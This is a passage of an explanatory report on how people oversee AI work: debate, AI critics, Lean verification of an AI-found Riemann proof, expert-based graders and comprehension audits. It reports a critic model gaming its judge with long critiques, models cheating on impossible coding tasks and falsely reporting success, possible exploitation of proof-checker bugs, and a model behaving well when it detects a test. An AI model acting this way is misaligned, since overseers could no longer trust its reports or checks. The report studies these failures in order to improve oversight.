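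Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotations added little, while a wrong verdict from it could still mislead them. Help that works for new evaluators may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later. Giving evaluators more practice might be cheaper than building them an assistant, at least for a task this easy to learn.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed debate as another kind of help. Two copies of an AI system argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Training rewards each copy for convincing the judge, so both should learn to expose the other's errors. The judge has to know enough to follow the dispute but doesn't need to be able to find the errors alone. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

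Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In a 2022 study, short debates about stories did not help human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and co-authors found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors found that debates between AI models also helped here, and that more persuasive debaters helped judges more.

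The judges in those two experiments had the training to understand the text but no access to it. A debater could settle many disputes by quoting the right passage, which is harder to do when the judge would not understand it. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and co-authors ran some tests with AI judges that involved no hidden text, and debate no longer consistently did better than letting the judge answer directly.

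Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 members of the public judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started out right, only 49.3% of them ended up right.

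Carro and colleagues tested obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. These topics are closer to what expert evaluators face. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Guessing between the two options would give 50% accuracy. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower than the other group, which left it more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

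An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to outperform. Most AI systems in real use are right far more often, and an evaluator can simply read the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people did better with debate, or any similar method, than by reading a modern model's preferred answer. Carro and colleagues' newer experiment doesn't make this comparison, because it again assigned the adviser a side.

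Debate was also one of the nine kinds of help in the Google DeepMind study. People who saw the AI rater argue both sides were right 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. They did not over-rely on the debate, but they may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other kind of help. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides.

### Critiques, and experts who read them

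A critique is simpler than a debate, because one AI model points out flaws in another's work. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critic models that find more of the real flaws also tend to report more flaws that don't exist.

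In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic by rewarding it for being convincing. The same model solved mathematics problems in one role and criticised the solutions in another, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it.

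In preliminary runs, however, the critic had learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit can also keep a critic from fully explaining a real flaw. A critic trained to convince people could learn to exploit their weaknesses too, even if a preference for length may not be one of them.

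No published debate experiment seems to have used expert judges. The closest evidence comes from experts who check AI reviews. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings.

If not objecting counts as approval, these experts approved 90% of right ratings and 56% of wrong ones. At those rates, if they checked a system that is right 83% of the time, only about 89% of the outputs they approved would be right. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they were not simply copying it, but they also made little use of what it got right.

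Experts can also approve critiques that they aren't qualified to judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On three separate critiques, one scientist wrote that they were not an expert in the procedure, but that "this critique seems reasonable". A comment like this is useful if the organiser then asks someone who knows the procedure, but a simple tick would have hidden the scientist's lack of expertise.

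### Crowd workers and string theory

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that help can make up for a very large gap in knowledge. He thinks even a giant team of average crowd workers would be poorly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, and that splitting the work into small tasks or having AI systems debate it probably wouldn't change that. Human string theorists might have the same trouble if AI produced string theory far beyond their level.

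A larger team helps only if its members can tell good arguments from bad ones better than chance. Suppose 101 workers each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the vote is no better than a coin toss. If false arguments sound slightly more convincing to them than true ones, so each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time.

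A debate might narrow a disagreement about a long paper to a single equation. This helps a judge who can tell whether the equation is correct, or who can learn to in an afternoon. But understanding an equation in string theory usually takes years of studying physics, and each explanation relies on other ideas that a crowd worker would have to accept on trust. With enough teaching, a crowd worker could learn to judge the equation, but by then they would know much more physics than the average crowd worker.

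None of the experiments so far tests this case. The fact-checking study used sentences that a clear quotation can confirm, such as one about nutrients feeding algae. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study had to understand a few hundred words about an unfamiliar topic. The outsiders who did little better than guessing on GPQA had a search engine but no AI help. A better test would be to insert errors into real physics papers and measure whether crowd workers with AI help approve the sound papers more often than the flawed ones.

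Carlsmith's doubt about crowd workers is probably right when the task is approving a whole paper, but they could still catch a plain contradiction or a missing reference. Carlsmith also thinks AI research at the level of top human experts is substantially easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level, because experts already evaluate each other's work.

He also expects the type of research to matter. Some work aims to improve a number that anyone can measure. In most natural sciences, evaluators can settle disagreements with experiments and mathematics. In philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can often only think and argue, and experts still disagree after doing so for a long time. AI help that consists of more arguments seems least promising in those fields.

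### When help replaces expertise

Help from AI can replace expertise when it gives evaluators something they can check themselves, such as an input that makes a program crash. When the judgement requires knowing what is missing, unusual or important, the help mostly saves an expert's time.

| Judgement | What AI can provide | Who can then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does a source support a sentence? | The relevant quotation | Most careful readers |
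| Does a program crash? | An input that makes it crash | Anyone who can run the program |
| Does a trial plan contradict itself on kidney patients? | The two conflicting passages | Most careful readers |
| Is a drug dose right for this patient? | Test results and dosing guidelines | A pharmacist, in less time |
| Is the main step of a proof valid? | A list of doubtful points | A specialist, in less time |

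In the first three rows, AI help makes it easier for non-experts to reject a bad output than to approve a good one, because approval still requires ruling out every other flaw. If approval matters most, an expert may still have to review whatever the non-experts did not reject.

Research on peer review also suggests that AI help complements experts more than it replaces them. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of statistical analyses caught technical errors that people often overlooked, but did worse than people at interpreting results and at criticism that requires subject knowledge. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that tried out AI-written reviews, complained that the reviews contained factual errors and showed a shallow understanding of particular fields.

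*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system designed to keep physicians in charge. The system interviewed simulated patients but left all individual medical advice to a physician, who reviewed the case afterwards. The physicians preferred its consultations to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other doctors who worked under the same restrictions. Physicians who don't have to conduct the interviews can probably oversee more patients, but the work still requires a physician's training.

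### Choosing what help to give

Whoever runs the evaluation should first decide which cases people will judge. A trial on outputs with known correct answers can show where the AI rater is least reliable and whether people do better there. If people do worse than the AI even on its least certain cases, sending them those cases will lower overall accuracy unless help or training improves their judgments.

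People should review some cases even when the AI's confidence is high. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI rater was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences it rated with low confidence and about 125 of the 1,638 it rated with high confidence, so more than half of its mistakes were in sentences that no one reviewed. It is sensible to also have people review a random sample of the high-confidence cases and every case in which a mistake would be very harmful.

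Quotations, test results and the location of a possible flaw are good things to show evaluators first, and the AI's verdict is best withheld until they have recorded their own judgement. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that this can reduce over-reliance on the AI. But many participants in Recchia and colleagues' study still grew more confident in wrong answers, even though they had recorded their initial view.

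A small trial should then compare people with AI help, people without it and the AI alone. If people with help score higher than people without it but lower than the AI, their improvement may come only from sometimes copying the AI. Their time may be better spent on a different set of cases.

If evaluators are right less often with the AI's help than without it in cases where the AI is wrong, they are relying on it too much. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 61.5% to 45% takes about 140 judgements with help and 140 without. Real outputs may contain too few errors, so the organiser will probably have to add known ones. An evaluator who ignores the help completely will pass this test, so the organiser also needs to check that help improves accuracy when the AI is right.

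The organiser should repeat the comparison when evaluators have gained experience or the AI system changes. This requires some evaluators to keep working without help, and the practice may protect them from losing skill. If they do as well as the evaluators with help, the organiser can remove the help and save the time spent reading it.

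## Replacing expert judgement with automatic checks

People who use AI help must still judge its output, but in some fields a program can do most of the judging. Automatic checking has gone furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the proof fills 17 million lines of code, or about 250,000 pages. Reading it at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work.

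A day later, the maintainers of Lean, the program that checks such proofs, and of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced that they had full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody has read all of it. Two organisations that support the software, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Checking a proof of this importance usually takes months, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

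### What Lean checks and what people must check

Published proofs leave many steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof must spell out every step, and each must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. It would not accept a citation of "standard arguments" in place of a step, which AI systems relied on in First Proof.

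But the kernel can't check whether the author has proved the intended statement. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. He gives a version that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

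People would soon notice that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted $n$ to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a correct proof of the restricted statement, which Fermat could already prove in the seventeenth century.

Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, and the joint statement answers all four for the Riemann hypothesis.

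| Possible fault | What rules it out | What the people involved must know |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean the Riemann hypothesis | Experts read the statement and its definitions | Number theory and Lean |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it | How to run the software |
| The code proves some other statement | Two programs compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement | How to run the software |
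| A checker accepted a false step | Several independent checkers examined the whole proof | How to run the software, once someone has built the checkers |

Mathlib already contained the statement, which takes two lines of code. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots,\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

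Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spaced. The statement excludes the negative even numbers, which are zeros that mathematicians already understood, and 1, where the usual function has no value. A number theorist who knows Lean can check these exclusions in minutes.

The definition of $\zeta$ needs more care. Its best-known formula is an infinite sum that doesn't settle on a value in the region the hypothesis concerns, so a definition using only this sum would be wrong. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted Mathlib's version. Because Alpöge used that version, neither he nor Claude could make the problem easier by rewording it.

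An author could also cheat by assuming the result. Lean can list every axiom, or starting assumption, that a theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the proof's Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition in them.

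### Faults in the checker

Checking programs have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. Successful compilation alone would therefore not have established that the proof in that code was correct.

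Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models have become very good at finding bugs that let a proof checker accept a false proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the required proof, though Breitner has seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response, he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

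Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes on a large computer. Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, took 28 minutes. Both worked on an exported copy that contains the proof steps but no code to run, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped to check a proof it had helped to write. The verdict does not depend on the AI's opinion, because anyone with a big enough computer can run the same programs. Dozens of people have compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

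### How much expert reading remains

For the Riemann hypothesis, the expert now has to understand two lines and the definitions behind them instead of following 17 million lines. In the earlier staffing example, the pool of specialists could judge 25 long papers a year at 80 hours each. If every paper came with a formal proof, and checking the statement took four hours, they could judge 500. The gain would be smaller at first because not all the specialists can read Lean.

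Some statements are also much longer. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

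Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof is good evidence against many errors, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't protect against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Experts only have to vet a definition once for every later theorem to be able to use it, but later theorems can use a bad definition just as easily. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalisation effort but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a poorly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

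### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann proof attracted dozens of volunteer checkers, but most AI-written proofs will attract far fewer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and considers 63% of the 372 fully solved.

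Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard counted about 45% of the papers as having some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the main theorem.

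OpenAI's announcement names no referees for the papers without Lean code. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records a warning in the company's release notes that some of these results "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in frontier mathematics.

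Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, which is less than 1%, but this counts only errors that someone found almost immediately. An undetected error can also spread to other papers. One paper in the release settles whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and its proof relies on two other papers from the same release. If each of these three papers had a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, and the errors were independent, the proof would have a 14% chance of failing.

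### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians gradually find through public scrutiny. But a mathematician can, in principle, check an intelligible proof without taking anyone's word for it.

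The argument about trust seems weaker than the one about understanding. Someone who runs con-leche on the Riemann proof has to trust some software, but doesn't have to trust Alpöge. Intelligible proofs can also be wrong. Alessandro Masullo claimed a 940-page, all-human proof of the same hypothesis. McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes* that about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

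De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Riemann proof has so far given people little insight. Buzzard said shortly after its release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The mathematician Terence Tao had already suggested what to do about this. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that McBurnett quotes, Tao predicted that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. He wanted mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. He thought the most valuable part of this was finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". On this view, an unreadable formal proof is a real result that still needs digestion.

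Work on understanding and explaining the Riemann proof began within days. Anthropic researchers and Claude rewrote it in about 300,000 lines. One mathematician directed three AI systems to write a 265-page explanation, and another produced a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush past the interesting ones. The First Proof referees had the same complaint.

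How much understanding people need depends on what they want to do with the result. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always gives the right answer can rely on a formal proof that it does, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's idea on another problem has to understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether this one earns the prize.

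### Grading by the standards of a few experts

Programs like Lean cannot check most AI work. For example, nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a news summary fair. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes the company Forum AI's substitute for such checks, an AI grader that applies the reasoning of a few experts.

Forum AI shows senior experts real AI answers and asks what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their verdict. Staff turn the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts, most of whom did not help write them, use the standards to grade a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. If the experts disagree too often, staff rewrite the unclear parts of the standards. Engineers then adjust an AI grader to match the experts' verdicts, but may no longer change the standards to suit it.

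The paper tests the method on AI answers about the news. In the table, an agreement score of 1 means two experts always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. The last column follows from the paper's recall figures.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts | Grader's labels that matched the expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to | 0.83 | 79% |
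| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 97% |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 86% |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 78% |

Agreement on political lean fell just short of the paper's minimum of 0.67. The grader was also much better at judging single sources than whole answers. Its ranking of answers by the overall quality of their sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

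Two AI agents that had to invent their own standards did worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16. This shows that a model doesn't arrive at the experts' standards by itself. It isn't a fair test of the whole method, though, because the agents had only a minimal description of the task and the experts' categories determined what counted as a bad source. A better comparison would use a model that had the finished standards but no further adjustment.

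The paper argues that companies can't credibly grade their own work. The same concern applies to the paper itself, since all five of its authors work at Forum AI.

The paper reports no test of the grader on questions outside the experts' field, and says that Forum AI must recruit new experts and write new standards for each new area. A grader using news standards might, for example, mark down a drug company's recall notice as commercial content, although a pharmacist would want to see it. The score would look as precise as any other. Even within the news, another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards.

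A grader like this saves time only when it has many answers to judge. Suppose building it takes experts 300 hours, and an expert could grade an answer in ten minutes. Experts could grade 1,800 answers in those 300 hours, so the grader isn't worth building for fewer than that.

### Errors that automatic graders leave behind

Agreement with experts can also become a poor guide to a grader's reliability once developers train a system to get high scores from that grader. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI agents that do safety research, but much of it applies to any work without a clear test of success.

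Training and review remove the errors that people or graders notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the kind they miss. Suppose a batch of work contains 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. The first review finds half the flaws. If the reviewer then checks the corrected work with the same success rates, they find only 18% of the remaining flaws, because 45 of those 50 are subtle.

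AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might never check for it.

Copies of a model, or models with similar training, tend to make the same mistakes, so several such graders can agree and all be wrong. Using the same model to do the work and to grade it is even riskier, because the grader may share the mistake it is supposed to catch.

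Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without running an experiment, and they concede that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite company tests from the first half of 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes misrepresent their work, but they don't measure how often reviewers would miss it. To find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team tell an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

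In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in safety research, a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Formal proofs are less vulnerable to missed errors, because the proof checker's kernel rejects a false step however natural it looks to a person. The remaining errors are most likely to be in the statement of the theorem, so experts should spend their time checking that.

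### Deciding what to leave to a machine

A program can fully check a task's output if someone can write down exactly what makes the output acceptable and the program can test every part of that condition. A qualified person must also confirm that the condition means what it should. Proving a theorem that Mathlib already states correctly is a task that meets these requirements.

An automatic grader should do only part of the checking if its verdicts only tend to match those of experts. Checking the sources in news answers is a good example, because experts agree well enough to measure how often the grader is wrong, and someone can usually correct a bad grade before it does much harm. The grader can handle routine answers while experts judge a random sample and any topic the standards don't cover. The sample matters even when agreement is high. On neutrality, the grader agreed with experts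 86% of the time, which still leaves about 140 disagreements in every 1,000 verdicts.

People should make the whole judgement themselves when experts can't agree on what a good output looks like and a mistake might do serious harm before anyone noticed. The decision to release a powerful AI system is one example, because nobody can yet write a testable definition of "safe" that covers everything that matters, and the release itself may be the first real test. AI can still look for contradictions in the evidence, but its approval should not settle the decision.

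Many jobs contain all three kinds of task. In the earlier example of a clinical trial plan, a program could redo the arithmetic, and an AI grader could check the citations, with an expert reviewing a sample. A physician would still need to judge the risk to patients.

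## Testing whether the overseers understand what they approve

A record that a qualified person approved an output doesn't show that the person understood it. Someone who approves a 2,000-line program after reading it for 30 seconds leaves the same record as someone who approves it after studying it all day.

Public statements about oversight often mention that people approve an AI's work, but not whether they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 speech in which Google's chief executive said that engineers approve the company's AI-generated code. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the auditors check that management processes exist, not what staff understand.

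Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. But a doctor may know that a diagnostic system is weak on rare diseases and still not understand a particular diagnosis it gives.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment which found that people who expect to answer for a decision tend to check it more carefully. Their claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless is therefore a little too strong, but an approver's name alone is still poor evidence that anyone has checked the decision.

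### What developers say about human review

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that once AI's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review it as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Some of these conditions already hold. Many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code roughly as good as human code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but reviewers still have to read them.

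An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the AI reviewer is useful. The estimate doesn't show how many bugs people catch that the AI reviewer would miss.

Some statements by staff are weaker evidence than they seem that overseers don't understand what they approve. One Anthropic employee reported having "no idea what I've been up to anymore", but was describing the days when everything breaks. Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore* takes its title from remarks by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to MIT Technology Review. Pachocki said that nobody edits code "all the time anymore", because staff manage groups of AI agents instead. Even people who no longer edit code may still read it.

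Two other OpenAI researchers do describe people reading less code. Daniel Selsam, who helped develop Lean and now barely looks at raw code, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have no choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read another's output. According to the posts, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

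OpenAI's official account, *Research acceleration* (2026), is compatible with theirs. It states that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but someone can make all these decisions without having read the code. These statements don't measure how much staff understand, and Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading developer publishes such a measure.

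### Thinner review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, and compared early 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

The study's main measure was the number of comments human reviewers left on the code. The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. Its last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly figures.

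| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline per line came from changes getting larger. Reviewers may therefore be reviewing each change almost as closely as before while covering far more code.

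Review fell most for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Another person reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, however, the June figure was 44%. Much of the drop therefore comes from changes in the mix of projects sampled.

A comment is also an imperfect sign of attention, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully may have nothing to say about it. The researchers could detect AI only where it left traces, such as a label on the change, so the "no AI detected" column includes some AI-written code. Leading developers may also review their private code differently. The study makes a decline in attention plausible, but researchers would need to question reviewers to find out what they understand.

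### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, and may include hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

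The auditors first study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so the team has no time to learn what it should already know. The meeting resembles an oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as somebody responsible can answer on each important point. The required depth depends on the topic.

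| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, where the team need know no more than the rest of the industry |

The limited tier is a response to the complaint that nobody fully understands modern AI models. A team can't explain why a neural network outputs one word rather than another, but it can explain which data it used and what its own software does when a training run crashes.

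A fictional example in the paper shows how a team could fail such a test. The team's software tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. A colleague has reviewed every code change, and all the automatic tests pass. The team leader describes the design well, then says the software leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the others. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has.

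This team would fail the audit. It would have to pause development of the software and hold back anything that depends on it until the team had checked for wrongly chosen models, fixed the fault and shown the auditors that it understood the code. A team with smaller gaps in understanding would pass on the condition that it closed them by a deadline. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

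Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits and no binding penalties. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

### How much a sample can show

Auditors can't examine everything, but they can detect a widespread loss of understanding from a small sample. If a share $f$ of contributions is not understood, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one of them is

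$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the overseers don't understand one in ten of the contributions they approve, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$. Nine audits are enough if the share is one in four, but it takes 45 if the share is one in 20. These figures hold whether the company produces a thousand contributions a year or a million, so the number of audits doesn't have to grow with AI's output.

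The calculation assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, 22 audits have an 80% chance of finding a case, and a 90% chance requires 32 audits. Even if auditors never missed a case, 22 passes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

Auditors can find problems sooner by looking where they expect them, for example in a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have declined. But some audits should remain random, because the failure rate among suspicious cases is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

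### What theoretical computer scientists now require

Researchers in theoretical computer science already face a version of this test. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee feared that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

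For the 2027 conference, the committee therefore requires a video with every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by an author visible on screen. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. STOC has asked for videos since 2020, originally because of the pandemic, as Huiberts (2026) recounts in *The STOC Video*. Their purpose now is to give reviewers evidence that the authors understand their work.

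STOC lets each author submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. It set the limit to control volume, but its public list showed 1,665 submissions in early November. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and each of the two previous conferences received about 800. The count predates the video deadline, so some papers may since have dropped out. ICLR, a machine learning conference whose submissions tripled in a year to 60,000, set a looser limit of 20 papers per author, but allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field.

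Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 830 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, which is much less time than checking the proofs would take. But an author can rehearse a recorded talk, and nobody can interrupt it. In the fictional audit, the team leader's prepared explanation was fine, and the gap appeared only when the auditor asked a second question. A short live conversation about a random sample of the papers would be a stronger test.

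Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This could penalise people who are nervous or presenting in a foreign language. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for both and to restate each answer in their own words so the speaker can correct misunderstandings.

### Planting known errors

A reviewer who can explain a piece of work may still miss what is wrong with it. To test whether reviewers notice errors, an organiser can insert known errors into the work they normally review and count how many they catch. Reviewers should know that the test exists but not which items belong to it. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the inserted errors and make sure that none reaches a real product.

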